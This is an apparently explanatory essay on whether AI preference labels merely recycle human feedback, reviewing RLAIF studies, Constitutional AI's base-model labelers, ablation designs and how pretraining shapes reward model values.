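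How a developer uses the labeler can matter more than its size. In another experiment, PaLM 2 XS scored each summary from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, and these scores replaced the reward model. This policy beat the baseline 74% of the time, or 65% after length correction. The corrected win rate was six points higher than before, even though the labeler's training, and so any human input stored in the model, was the same.

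Lee and colleagues also trained one policy on labels from the plainest prompt and another on labels from the detailed prompt, which had slightly higher agreement with human labels. Here the labels with higher agreement produced the policy that evaluators preferred, 59% of the time or 55% after length correction. However, the reward model trained on those labels predicted held-out human labels less accurately than the plain-prompt one, at 74.2% against 77.9%. Labeler agreement and reward model accuracy both measure how well a model predicts human choices, yet each was higher for a different policy. Lee and colleagues caution that two policies are too few for a general conclusion.

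Labels that are useful alone may add nothing to the labels a developer already has. When Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on human and AI labels together, the resulting policy beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone. The difference wasn't significant, and evaluators had no clear preference between the two policies. We can't predict this from an agreement score, because the score doesn't depend on which other labels are available.

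### Why equal win rates don't show equal information

Two policies can tie because the test is too imprecise to separate them. Lee and colleagues report a p-value of 0.07 for the 3-point gap between the large and small labelers, which implies a standard error of about 1.7 points. If their comparison with human labels was similarly precise, the gap between 71% and 73% is compatible with anything from a 5-point advantage for human labels to a 1-point advantage for AI labels.

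Results for the same training recipe also varied between experiments. The policy trained on detailed-prompt labels beat the baseline 71% of the time in the main comparison but 67% in the prompt experiment. For human labels, the length-corrected win rate was 61% in the main comparison and 67% in the experiment that combined labels. These shifts are larger than the difference between AI and human labels that the study was meant to detect.

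Two policies can also tie because both learned something easy, such as writing longer responses. Lee and colleagues found that on another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither kind of label gave a meaningful improvement over the baseline after length correction.

The choice of checkpoint may have made the policies more alike. For each policy, Lee and colleagues picked four checkpoints with high rewards, had a language model judge the checkpoints' responses against the baseline's, and read about a dozen examples themselves. Both AI and human judgment therefore influenced the selection of each policy, whether it was trained on AI or human labels.

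Even a perfectly precise test could produce a tie, since different labels can lead to similar policies. Suppose people prefer response A to response B with probability 0.80, and a labeler reports their choice but reverses it at random 25% of the time. The labeler then picks A with probability

$$0.80 \times 0.75 + 0.20 \times 0.25 = 0.65.$$

The score gap that fits these labels is 0.62, compared with 1.39 for the human labels. The random mistakes shrink the gap but don't change which response scores higher. If the starting model was equally likely to write either response, training on the human labels with a penalty coefficient $\tau$ of 1 would give a policy that favors A by 4 to 1. A developer can get the same odds from the noisy labels by lowering $\tau$ to about 0.45. The noisy labels carry less information per pair, but with enough pairs the policy may be just as good.

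A systematic mistake can change the policy a great deal while lowering agreement only slightly, whereas the 25% of random reversals in the previous example could be almost harmless. Suppose a labeler is accurate except that it adds one point to the score of any response with a bulleted list. If a tenth of the pairs compare a response with a list to one without, and the extra point changes the labeler's choice on half of those, agreement falls by 5 percentage points. But the policy can write a list for every prompt, and with $\tau$ at 0.5, the extra point multiplies the odds of a list by $e^2$, or about 7.4.

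Policies with similar win rates may also fail in different ways. In the summaries they read, Lee and colleagues noticed that the policy trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible details, such as the age of a post's author, when the policy trained on AI labels did not. The policy trained on AI labels sometimes wrote run-on sentences. These patterns may not hold more widely, because a blind comparison of 70 examples found no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence. Win rates couldn't have shown them, since each comparison reduces all of a response's strengths and weaknesses to one choice.

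### When the labeler is stronger than the source of the demonstrations

A win rate over a supervised baseline also depends on how good the baseline was. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, argue that many apparent gains from AI labels were due to a weak baseline. Developers of open models had often used GPT-3.5 to write the demonstrations and the stronger GPT-4 to label preferences. Preference training could then look effective only because it was the first stage at which the policy learned from the stronger model.

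To test this, they took about 46,000 instructions from ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations with GPT-3.5. They trained several base models on demonstrations for 10% of the instructions, then on AI preference labels for the rest using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They compared this with training on demonstrations for all the instructions. Either GPT-4 or Claude supplied the labels, and the same model judged the finished policies.

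Training on AI labels after GPT-3.5 demonstrations usually raised the win rate by more than 10 points. But training on GPT-4 or Claude demonstrations alone matched or beat training on GPT-3.5 demonstrations followed by AI labels. Adding preference training after the stronger demonstrations gave little or no further benefit, even though the labeler was also the judge, which should have favored policies trained on its own labels.

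The study has no human judges and no policies trained on human labels, so we can't use it to compare AI labels with human ones. It does limit what we can infer from an improvement over a baseline. The improvement would look the same whether an RLHF-tuned labeler such as GPT-4 passed on its greater ability, the human feedback from its training, or both. GPT-4's demonstrations can also pass on human feedback.

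Lee and colleagues' large labeler was much more capable than the policy, which might explain part of the gain. This gap can't explain all of it, since PaLM 2 XS labels improved a policy of the same size. In the helpfulness task, the starting policy and the model that scored its replies were the same checkpoint, and the trained policy still beat the baseline 66% of the time.

Sharma and colleagues also show that the responses being compared can limit a policy even when every label is correct. They simulated a choice among 100 actions, with a teacher whose actions ranked around the 80th percentile and a student whose actions ranked around the 40th. A student that learned from 500,000 correctly labeled pairs of its own actions did worse than one that copied 500,000 of the teacher's actions. The student's pairs contained too few good actions for the labels to reinforce. In such a setting, better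 labels from any source would make little difference.

The model being trained also matters. Mistral 7B reached a win rate of 71.1% when trained on preference pairs built from its own responses and 68.5% when trained on pairs built from Llama 7B's responses. Llama 7B reached 45.0% with its own pairs and 47.6% with Mistral's. Changing the base model shifted the win rate by more than 20 points, compared with about 3 points for changing the pairs.

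### Mixing human and AI labels

Developers rarely have to choose between all human labels and all AI labels. The simplest mixture puts both into one training set, and a short calculation shows why Xia and colleagues warn against relying on it. Take $n$ human labels and $N$ AI labels on similar pairs, and let $g$ and $\tilde{g}$ be the probabilities that a person and the labeler prefer the first response. The average label in the combined set is then

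$$\frac{n g + N\tilde{g}}{n+N} = g + \frac{N}{n+N}(\tilde{g}-g).$$

If 6% of the labels are human and the rest come from an AI, 94% of the AI's bias remains. The human labels remove much more of that bias if they replace the AI's wrong labels.

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for finding those pairs. GPT-4o labels the whole dataset, and a reward model trains on its labels. If the reward model scores the response GPT-4o chose much higher than the one it rejected, the label is probably right. If the scores are close, or the rejected response scores higher, the label is suspect. The method reverses the labels where the rejected response leads by the most and sends other suspect pairs to people. It then trains a new reward model on the human labels and the more reliable AI labels, and repeats the process.

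On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, this raised accuracy on held-out pairs from 74.7% to 89.6% with human labels for 6% of the dataset. On the Reddit summaries, it raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7%. The gain per human label on the Anthropic data was 15.9 times as large as with randomly chosen pairs, which implies that human labels on random pairs added only about one percentage point. That is close to what we would expect from correcting 6% of the labeler's errors.

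Xu and colleagues then used DPO to train policies on the different sets of labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rather than people, compared each policy's responses with those of a supervised baseline.

| Labels used for training | Anthropic data | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o plus targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
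| All human, original labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| All human, after corrections by a model | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Xu and colleagues considered many of the original human labels to be mistakes, so they trained a reward model on the full human dataset and reversed every label that differed from its prediction. This changed 25% of the labels in the Anthropic data and 20% in the Reddit data. They treated these corrected labels as the true human preferences in all their experiments, including when they simulated asking people about suspect pairs.

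The 6–7% figure may therefore be misleading. Each simulated human answer could reflect patterns the correcting model learned from the entire human dataset, so the targeted labels may contain information from many more human judgments than there are targeted labels. The corrections also make the labels easier for another reward model to predict. An accuracy near 90% would exceed the 85.4% ceiling calculated earlier for raters who agree 75% of the time.

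Policies trained on the original human labels beat those trained only on GPT-4o's labels by just 1.8 points on the Anthropic data and 0.2 on the summaries. With 4,000 test prompts per dataset, gaps this small could be due to chance. Correcting the human labels with a model improved the Anthropic policy by 4.7 points, more than twice the 1.8-point gap.

The benefit of human labels also depends heavily on the training method, so testing only one method can make them seem nearly worthless. In a test with GPT-4o mini as the labeler, Xu and colleagues turned off two parts of their method: repeating each human label four times in the training data, and leaving out doubtful AI labels. After five rounds, accuracy on the Anthropic data was 75.8%, almost the same as the 75.7% with no human labels. With both parts turned on, the same number of human labels brought accuracy to 87.7%.

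Adding too many AI labels can also make results worse. *DeDPO* (2026) tested this for image generators, with 1,200 human-labeled pairs and a growing number of AI-labeled ones. Under ordinary DPO, an automated quality score peaked at 21.82 with 8,000 AI-labeled pairs and fell to 21.69 with 98,000. The decline is small, and image preferences may behave differently from text preferences, but it is consistent with the averaging formula, in which the fixed set of human labels counts for less as AI labels accumulate. The study's method, which corrects for bias in the AI labels, gave better results across the dataset sizes tested.

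### What redundancy would imply

In Lee and colleagues' summarization task, AI labels and human labels worked about equally well, and combining them did no better than using either one alone. This result is consistent with the two sources being redundant, but it doesn't prove that they are, or that the AI labels are human feedback in another form.

A human label can be redundant even if the AI labeler doesn't copy human raters. Suppose every pair has a better response, an AI labeler identifies it 90% of the time, a human rater identifies it 85% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They agree on 78% of pairs. When they disagree, the AI labeler is right 61% of the time, so a developer who wants the most accurate label should always keep the AI labeler's choice, and the human label never changes the decision. The human label would still help the developer judge how confident to be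 in each choice, so some training methods could benefit from it.

Recycled human feedback isn't necessarily redundant. In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024), a small model trains on labeled pairs and then labels a much larger set. If people supplied the original labels, the new ones are recycled human feedback. They can still improve a policy, because they apply what the labeler learned to pairs that nobody has judged. An RLHF-tuned labeler could do the same with feedback from raters whose labels the developer has never seen. So even if AI labels add something to a set of human labels, they may still be recycled human feedback.

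If redundancy held up in larger tests, it would mainly help a developer decide which labels to stop buying for a given task, policy and training method. It wouldn't show where the information in the AI labels came from. Lee and colleagues' comparison helps with that question chiefly because of how the labeler was trained. PaLM 2 L had not been trained with reinforcement learning, yet its labels produced policies about as good as those trained on human labels. That performance probably came mostly from pretraining text and demonstrations, although the demonstrations could have carried some earlier feedback.

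## Replacing an RLHF-tuned labeler with a base model

PaLM 2 L produced useful labels without any reinforcement learning, but Lee and colleagues didn't compare it with an RLHF-tuned version of the same model. Researchers need that comparison to find out how many labels human feedback changes.

### An ideal ablation

The cleanest design would use four models from one family: a base model, an instruction-tuned model, a human-label model and a scrambled-label model. The human-label model gets additional preference training on human labels. The scrambled-label model gets the same preference training on the same responses, except that a coin flip determines which response in each pair counts as better. All four models then label the same new pairs.

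| Models compared | What differs | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Base and instruction-tuned | Demonstrations | Skill at answering the question, plus any taste the demonstrations convey |
| Instruction-tuned and scrambled-label | Preference training with uninformative verdicts | Side effects of the training |
| Scrambled-label and human-label | The human verdicts | Recycled human feedback |
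| Base and human-label | Everything above | A mixture |

Two training runs on identical data also produce slightly different labelers, so the researchers need to know how much variation to expect. If the scrambled-label and human-label models disagree on 18% of pairs, and two human-label models trained with different random seeds disagree on 6%, some of the 18% is ordinary variation between runs.

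How well the scrambled-label model works as a control depends on the training method. For each pair, DPO minimizes $-\log\sigma(z)$, where $z$ measures how far training has shifted the model toward the response marked as better. If a coin flip decides the marking, the average loss is

$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(z)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-z),$$

which is lowest at $z=0$, where training began. Apart from any coin flips it memorizes, the model should stay close to the instruction-tuned one. Reinforcement learning with a separate reward model is riskier. A reward model trained on coin flips still picks up small accidental preferences, and reinforcement learning amplifies them. The resulting model may become a poor judge of anything, which would make human feedback look more valuable than it is. Researchers could check for this by giving every version some easy comparisons with factual answers, such as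 which of two sums is correct.

Each model also needs a prompt that suits it. A base model continues documents, so it tends to do best when the question looks like the next item in a list of solved examples, while a chat model is trained to respond to requests. If the researchers use human labels to choose the prompts, they should try the same number for each model, because a model tested with more prompts has more chances to score well by chance.

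Some of the necessary models already exist. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a study on a different subject, used eight checkpoints from the Olmo 3 family: base, supervised fine-tuned, DPO-trained and reasoning models, each at 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Anyone using them for this ablation would need to check whether the DPO stage used human verdicts, and to train the scrambled-label model themselves.

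### Constitutional AI's labelers

*Constitutional AI* is the best-known use of a base model as a preference labeler. It dates from 2022 and its largest models had 52 billion parameters, so its results are now mostly of historical interest. Its design is still worth studying because it removed human preference labels from one part of the process but kept them in several others.

Bai and colleagues began with an assistant trained by RLHF for helpfulness only. The assistant answered a harmful prompt, then criticized its answer in light of a written principle and rewrote it, four times in all. The researchers then fine-tuned a base model on all the revisions, mixed with the helpful assistant's answers to ordinary requests.

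Next, this fine-tuned model generated two responses to each harmful prompt. The labeler, a base model, received some worked examples, the conversation, one of 16 principles picked at random, and the two responses, marked (A) and (B). One principle was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The labeler's probabilities for (A) and (B) became a soft label. Bai and colleagues trained a single reward model on these harmlessness labels and human helpfulness labels, then used it for reinforcement learning.

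The labeler had no preference training, so these harmlessness labels contained no recycled human feedback in the strict sense, unless the pretraining text included some. Crowdworkers still judged the resulting policies significantly more harmless than policies trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. They compared 24 model snapshots, making 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness.

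That result overstates the advantage of AI labels, because the standard for a good answer had changed. The crowdworkers who supplied the human harmlessness labels had often rewarded evasive replies, such as flat refusals. For the final evaluation, Bai and colleagues hired workers through a different company and told them to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one when both were harmless. The policy trained on human labels had learned the older standard, but Bai and colleagues could write the new one into the principles. They included principles against preachy or overreactive responses and report that this kind of language seemed to help.

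#### The runs with written reasoning

In another set of runs, the labeler reasoned step by step before choosing. Bai and colleagues used the helpful RLHF model for this because it wrote better reasoning than the base model. Crowdworkers found the resulting policy slightly less helpful and slightly more harmless than the one trained on the base model's labels.

This difference may not be due to the labeler's human feedback, because several other things changed too. The labeler wrote out its reasoning, the prompt took the form of a conversation, and the worked examples included handwritten reasoning. Bai and colleagues also limited every label to between 40% and 60%, because a model that has written out its reasoning for an answer tends to give that answer a probability near 100%.

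Clamping alone could have had a large effect. A label of 0.98 trains the reward model toward a score gap of 3.9, but clamping the label to 0.60 reduces that target to 0.41. The human helpfulness labels in the same dataset were not clamped, so clamping probably also changed how much harmlessness counted relative to helpfulness. Bai and colleagues found that policies gave more extreme responses without clamping.

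The human feedback used to train the helpful RLHF model covered only helpfulness. Even if the labeler had been the only difference, replacing this model with a base model would have measured only how feedback on helpfulness affects judgments about harm. Human feedback on harm may have a very different effect.

#### The 438-question test

Bai and colleagues also compared judges directly on 438 pairs of responses. They had written 221 of the pairs for earlier work, and models could already identify the better response in well over 90% of these. The other 217 were harder and mostly concerned subtle harms, including cases where an evasive answer was worse than a harmless and helpful one.

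Preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels scored each response separately, while base models and helpful RLHF models answered the same questions as multiple choice. Reasoning step by step helped the larger models considerably, and averaging over five samples of reasoning helped a little more. Bai and colleagues concluded from the trend that models larger than 52 billion parameters would be competitive with the preference models.

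This test comes closer to an ablation than the training runs do, since judges with and without human feedback faced the same questions. But the two kinds of judge also produced their answers in different ways, and the answer key came from the researchers rather than the crowdworkers. If the preference models had learned to reward evasiveness, they would have scored worse on the newer questions for it. The test also has only 438 questions. At around 80% accuracy, that gives a standard error of about two points, so a gap of three or four points between two judges could easily be chance.

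#### The human input that remained

The base-model labeler was only one part of the system. The main runs still included at least these human inputs:

| Input | Amount |
|---|---|
| Human helpfulness comparisons for the reward model | 135,296, alongside 182,831 AI harmlessness comparisons |
| Harmful prompts written by people | 42,496 of 182,831 |
| Principles for labeling | 16, plus another 16 for critiques and revisions |
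| Worked examples in the labeler's prompt | A small handwritten set |
| Training text written by the helpful RLHF model | About a million responses |

Human comparisons made up 43% of the reward model's training data. The last row comes from four revisions for each harmful prompt and two answers for each of 135,296 helpfulness prompts. Those responses trained the model that wrote the pairs, so human feedback had already influenced both answers the base model chose between. If earlier raters had liked a warm tone, for example, both answers might have been warm. The label would then contain no information about tone, and the policy would probably be warm whichever answer the labeler chose.

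Bai and colleagues expected that a developer could also achieve helpfulness without human feedback by starting from a base model and prompting it extensively, but they left this for future work.

### The labeler in *Specific versus General Principles*

Anthropic kept using base models as labelers in its follow-up, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai et al., 2023). The researchers wrote four principles against each of five traits in chatbot responses, including stated desires for power and for self-preservation, and had a base model choose between the two responses in each pair. The responses came from a helpful RLHF model that they had stopped training early because a partly trained model gave more varied answers.

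A preference model trained on these labels was much better at rejecting the five traits than preference models trained on human feedback. This result and the labeler's lack of preference training make the principles, and the labeler's understanding of them, a much better explanation for the improvement than recycled human feedback.

Kundu and colleagues then replaced the specific principles with an instruction to do what is best for humanity. The resulting preference model was nearly as good at rejecting the five traits, and it detected ordinary harmful content better than one trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. The labeler has to work out nearly everything such a short instruction implies, and a base model can do that only from its pretraining text and the examples in its prompt. Kundu and colleagues consider this a drawback because it leaves important moral questions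 to an opaque model.

As in the earlier study, they used human helpfulness labels when they trained the final policy.

### What the training history of PaLM 2 rules out

Lee and colleagues called their labelers "off-the-shelf", meaning models pretrained or instruction-tuned for general use but not fine-tuned for a specific task. These models were not trained with reinforcement learning, which rules out the standard form of RLHF as a source of their labels.

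Human judgments could still have reached the labelers through the demonstrations, especially if developers used ratings to decide which ones to keep. OpenAI had also published its summary comparisons in 2020, so PaLM 2's pretraining text could have included them. Nothing in the study suggests that these routes mattered much, but its description of the labelers doesn't rule them out.

A bigger limitation is the lack of a comparison with an RLHF-tuned version of the same model. PaLM 2 L reached 78% agreement on summaries without RLHF, but a tuned version might have done better, worse or equally well.

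### Can a base model judge at all?

A base model may contain information about which response people would prefer and still fail to answer the question or use the requested format. If its labels are worse than the RLHF-tuned labeler's, we can't tell whether it lacks that information or can't do the labeling task.

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed recent evidence on this problem in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*. They studied how much of people's taste written criteria can capture, using human choices such as whether a conference accepted a paper. An AI judge scored each text on a list of criteria, and another model learned how to weight the scores to predict the human choice. To check whether the judge's post-training affected the results, they compared the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B.

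The judges scored texts on 24 criteria for each of three tasks: predicting whether a conference accepted a paper, whether a US federal agency responded to a public comment, and whether a short story on Reddit got many upvotes. The success metric was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case, such as an accepted paper, gets a higher predicted score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

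Spangher and colleagues tested whether each judge worked at all by mixing 30 real texts with 30 texts of shuffled words and checking how reliably the judge scored the real ones higher. A judge needed an AUC of at least 0.80 to pass.

Base Gemma failed on all three tasks, with 0.75 for papers, 0.63 for stories and, slightly worse than guessing, 0.47 for agency comments. The instruct version passed all three. Base Llama did better on this test, but when it wrote out its scores, it gave only 0 or 10. Instruct Llama had a similar problem, giving 95% of stories the same score. Spangher and colleagues concluded that base models of these sizes cannot judge text against written criteria. The difference between base and instruct judges therefore reflects both the ability to judge that training gave the model and whatever training taught it about people's preferences.

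They then tried to make the comparison fairer by tailoring the prompts to each judge. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the criteria over three rounds without access to the human outcomes. To test a rewrite, the judge scored 80 texts, and a separate model inferred the criterion from only the 12 highest-scoring and 12 lowest-scoring texts. The judge then scored the remaining 56 texts using the inferred criterion. If these scores ranked the 56 texts in a similar order to the original scores, the judge was applying the criterion consistently enough for another model to recognize it.

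Each cell below gives the AUC for the base judge, followed by the instruct judge.

| Judge and method | Papers | Agency comments | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, written scores | 0.524, 0.582 | 0.545, 0.677 | 0.558, 0.543 |
| Llama, score probabilities | 0.546, 0.625 | 0.601, 0.674 | 0.603, 0.599 |
| Llama, probabilities and tailored prompts | 0.570, 0.632 | 0.638, 0.691 | 0.601, 0.592 |
| Gemma, score probabilities | 0.559, 0.663 | 0.601, 0.651 | 0.564, 0.642 |
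| Gemma, probabilities and tailored prompts | 0.568, 0.668 | 0.596, 0.653 | 0.573, 0.646 |

On agency comments, instruct Llama's advantage over the base model fell from 0.132 with written scores to 0.073 with score probabilities, and to 0.053 with tailored prompts. The two models did not change, so 60% of the original gap came from how the researchers asked for and read the scores. On the paper task, these changes did not shrink the gap. Llama's was 0.058 with written scores and 0.062 after both changes, and Gemma's stayed near 0.10.

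The base judges could probably perform better than they did with the tailored prompts. Spangher and colleagues note that most prompt rewrites can't help a judge that gives every text nearly the same score. The model that rewrote the prompts was also a chat model whose training probably included preference labels, so even the base judges' prompts may have reflected some human feedback.

Base Gemma scored shuffled words as highly as real agency comments, but its scores still predicted the agency's response with an AUC of about 0.60. This was possible because the model that combined the scores learned from human outcomes which ones to use as they were and which to reverse. An RLAIF developer who uses a labeler's choices directly doesn't have this correction, so a base model could contain a lot of information about people's preferences and still produce poor labels.

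The study was about judging texts against criteria, and its instruct models had been trained on both demonstrations and preferences. It therefore can't isolate the effect of human preference labels, even if we set aside the problem of judging ability. Spangher and colleagues report in the main text that what this training adds doesn't differ meaningfully between fields, but in the appendix they leave open whether it explains the limits of written criteria.

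#### Studies that separate later stages of training

*VERA* (2026), a study of how far to trust AI judges, tested the same judges before specialized training, after supervised training on judging tasks, and after further training with DPO. The DPO stage changed accuracy by at most 0.79% across two tasks and two model sizes. This fits the idea that preference training adds little once a judge has had supervised training. But it is weak evidence about human feedback, because the DPO stage was part of the judge's specialized training rather than general RLHF. Many verdicts could also have changed while overall accuracy stayed the same.

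Human preference labels made a clear difference in a narrower setting, where *LLMAdBench* (2026) tested whether AI judges could predict people's preferences about advertising in chatbot responses. A Qwen3 judge with 8 billion parameters, trained on human preferences with DPO, beat the majority vote of eight judges without this training. Adding more general-purpose judges didn't replace the human labels, probably because these judges tended to make the same mistakes.

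Even here, some of the gain may come from skill at the task rather than knowledge of what people like. The judges could call ties but differed widely in how often they did. A judge trained on human labels can learn how often people call ties and agree with them more for that reason alone.

### Dividing credit between judging skill and human feedback

To see how much the confound can matter, suppose researchers build four versions of a labeler, one for each combination of with or without judging skill and with or without human feedback, and measure how often each agrees with human raters.

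| | Without judging skill | With judging skill |
|---|---|---|
| Without human feedback | 55% | 74% |
| With human feedback | 62% | 78% |

A comparison between a base model and an RLHF-tuned one uses only the 55% and 78% figures. If the researchers attribute the whole 23-point difference to human feedback, they greatly overstate its effect.

Human feedback adds 7 points to a labeler without judging skill (from 55% to 62%) but only 4 points to one that already has it (from 74% to 78%). The Shapley value averages the two:

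$$\frac{(62-55)+(78-74)}{2} = 5.5 \text{ points}.$$

Judging skill adds 19 points if it comes first and 16 if it comes last, for an average of 17.5. The main advantage of the Shapley value is that the two averages sum to the full 23 points.

For a practical decision, one of the other figures is usually more useful than the average of 5.5 points, which doesn't match the difference between any two versions in the table. If a developer's labeler is already instruction-tuned, human feedback would add 4 points. The average is a reasonable way to divide credit between the two ingredients, but it treats both orders as equally relevant, even though developers almost always teach a model to follow instructions before they give it preference training.

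The table is hard to fill in in practice. Researchers could teach judging skill without human preferences by training a base model on comparisons with checkable answers, such as which proof is valid or which summary has fewer words. It is harder to train a model on human feedback without teaching it judging skill, because learning from preference labels also gives it practice at comparing responses. The scrambled-label model wouldn't fully solve this, since comparing responses doesn't help predict random labels and the model might never learn to do it.

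### Recent pipelines that label with base models

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, introduces Internal Coherence Maximization, a method that comes close to providing judging skill without human feedback. The algorithm has a base model label a set of examples and searches for labels such that the model can predict each one from the others. The researchers then fine-tune the model on its own labels.

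The tests covered checking math solutions, identifying true answers and choosing between chatbot responses. The base models were from the Llama 3 family, and the one used for the chatbot task had 70 billion parameters. Across these tests, training on the model's own labels worked as well as training on labels the researchers treated as correct, and better than training on labels from crowdworkers.

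A larger base model, fine-tuned on labels it generated itself, can apparently turn what it learned from text into usable preference labels. The failures of base judges with 8 and 12 billion parameters therefore don't show that base models lack the relevant knowledge. Much of the gap between an ordinary base labeler and an RLHF-tuned one could come from a difference in judging skill, but nobody has used this method to count how many labels human feedback changes.

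The researchers also trained a reward model this way and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) applied a similar method to moral judgments. The algorithm labeled 4,000 examples, which were used to train a reward model based on Mistral. That model labeled the rest of the data, and a final reward model was trained on the whole set. The final model's accuracy was between 71.3% and 75.4%, close to that of a reward model trained on human labels.

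Without human labels in the reward model, these pipelines can still contain human feedback in the responses being compared or in the model that developers then train, as in *Constitutional AI*.

#### Chatbot text in pretraining data

Recent base models may also have learned indirectly from human feedback before any preference training. Bai and colleagues' labelers predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Spangher and colleagues give December 2023 as the cutoff for Llama 3.1's pretraining data, when people had been posting chatbot answers online for a year. RLHF had influenced many of those answers, so a base model trained to predict them also learned something about the style raters had rewarded.

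A pretraining corpus could contain a lot of chatbot text even if such text is a small fraction of the total. One thousandth of a corpus of 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process) would be 10 billion tokens. At 500 tokens each, Bai and colleagues' 135,296 helpfulness comparisons would total about 70 million. The corpus would then contain nearly 150 times as much text influenced by human feedback, although most of it would have no preference label.

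Without verdicts, this text works more like demonstrations than preference labels. But it probably contains some verdicts too, because people are more likely to post answers they find impressive, and companies have published preference datasets on public websites. A labeler pretrained on one of those datasets could reproduce its verdicts directly, even though its developers would correctly call it a base model.

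In the ablation, a base labeler's poor judging makes human feedback look more important than it is, while any feedback it has already absorbed from chatbot text makes human feedback look less important. We have no good estimate of either error, so we can't assume they cancel out.

A general bias toward chatbot style would affect a labeler's choices on old and new texts alike, so testing the two separately wouldn't rule it out. Spangher and colleagues ran such a test to see whether their results depended on texts that could have been in Llama's pretraining data, and found almost no difference between texts from before and after the cutoff. That is a good check for memorized examples.

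A better test would train two base models on the same corpus, except that one model's copy would have its chatbot text replaced with human writing on similar topics. Both models would learn to judge responses from comparisons with checkable answers, then label the same response pairs. Any difference between their labels larger than the normal variation between training runs would estimate the effect of the chatbot text, including any human feedback it carried. The experiment would be expensive at the scale of current models. It would also require a reliable way to detect chatbot text, and detecting it gets harder as people edit it and copy its style.

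## Changing the pretrained model while keeping the preference data fixed

Pretraining two models just to compare them is expensive, but companies have already released many models pretrained on different text. Researchers can train a reward model from each of these on the same preference labels. Because the labels are identical, any difference in how the reward models score responses must come from the starting models or from chance.

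### The crossed design

With one set of labels, researchers can show that the starting model matters, but not how much it matters compared with the labels. To compare the two, they need to vary both. Suppose they train four reward models, one for each combination of two starting models and two sets of labels. They then show each reward model pairs of responses in which one response advises the user to rely on friends and the other advises them to act alone. The invented figures below give the share of pairs in which each reward model prefers acting alone.

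| | Label set 1 | Label set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model A | 70% | 50% |
| Starting model B | 60% | 36% |

Changing the pretrained model moves the result by 10 points with the first set of labels and 14 with the second, or 12 on average. Changing the labels moves it by 20 or 24 points, depending on the pretrained model, or 22 on average. The labels therefore have nearly twice the effect, but this comparison applies only to these models and labels. If the two sets of labels had come from raters with the same tastes, switching between them would have had almost no effect, even if the reward models had learned everything from the labels.

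In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) used this design to study cognitive biases, such as choosing a higher figure after seeing a high number in the question. They fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and separately on the other's, using three random seeds for each combination. Across 32 biases, models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models that shared only instruction data. The same was true of existing versions of Llama 2 and Mistral.

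That experiment involved no preference labels, and OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as in their pretraining text. This second problem affects nearly every study that compares existing models, so an effect of the starting model can't be attributed to its pretraining text alone.

### "Love" and "Freedom"

Reward models are convenient to study because they can score any text. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a response to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies had about 256,000 tokens for reward models built on Google's Gemma and 128,000 for those built on Meta's Llama 3. One developer had trained reward models from both families on the same preference data. The Gemma-based one gave its highest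 scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom".

According to a follow-up study, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* by Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), the earlier result showed that the choice of starting model explained about 27% of the variance in token-rank differences between the ten models. This figure is not the share of a preference label that comes from pretraining.

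The 27% figure describes differences between reward models, so it excludes anything that all ten learned from pretraining. That includes the enormous effect of learning language, without which a reward model could not score "love" as a better answer than a fragment of computer code. The figure also depends on which models are in the sample. If all ten had been built on the same model, the starting model would have explained 0% of the variance.

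The 27% also comes from an analysis that considered only the starting model. In 2025, Christian and colleagues tried adding the developer, the number of parameters and the reward model's rank on RewardBench, a public leaderboard. In the best-fitting regression, the coefficient was 0.05 for the starting model and 0.69 for leaderboard rank. The 0.05 may understate the starting model's role, because the two variables are correlated. The three highest-ranked of the ten reward models were all built on Gemma, and the next six on Llama.

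The study also did not measure how often changing the pretrained model would change a preference label. It compared how reward models ranked every token in their vocabularies, most of which a chatbot would never give as an answer. Two reward models can rank those tokens very differently and still choose the same response in almost every realistic pair.

### Agency and communion in ten reward models

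For the follow-up, Christian and colleagues wrote 54 versions of the prompt, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. They again tested ten leading reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. This time they focused on 263 words from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure agency, which concerns individual goals (such as "success" and "freedom"), and communion, which concerns relationships (such as "love" and "friends").

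When the prompt asked for the best thing, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based ones did. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. A reward model that simply scored familiar words highly would favor the same words under both prompts, so familiarity alone would not explain the reversal. The differences were medium-sized, with a Cohen's d (the gap between group averages in standard deviations) of 0.40 to 0.43.

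The Llama-based reward models preferred agency only relative to the Gemma-based ones, as both groups had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. The Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while the Gemma-based models had five communion words and no agency words.

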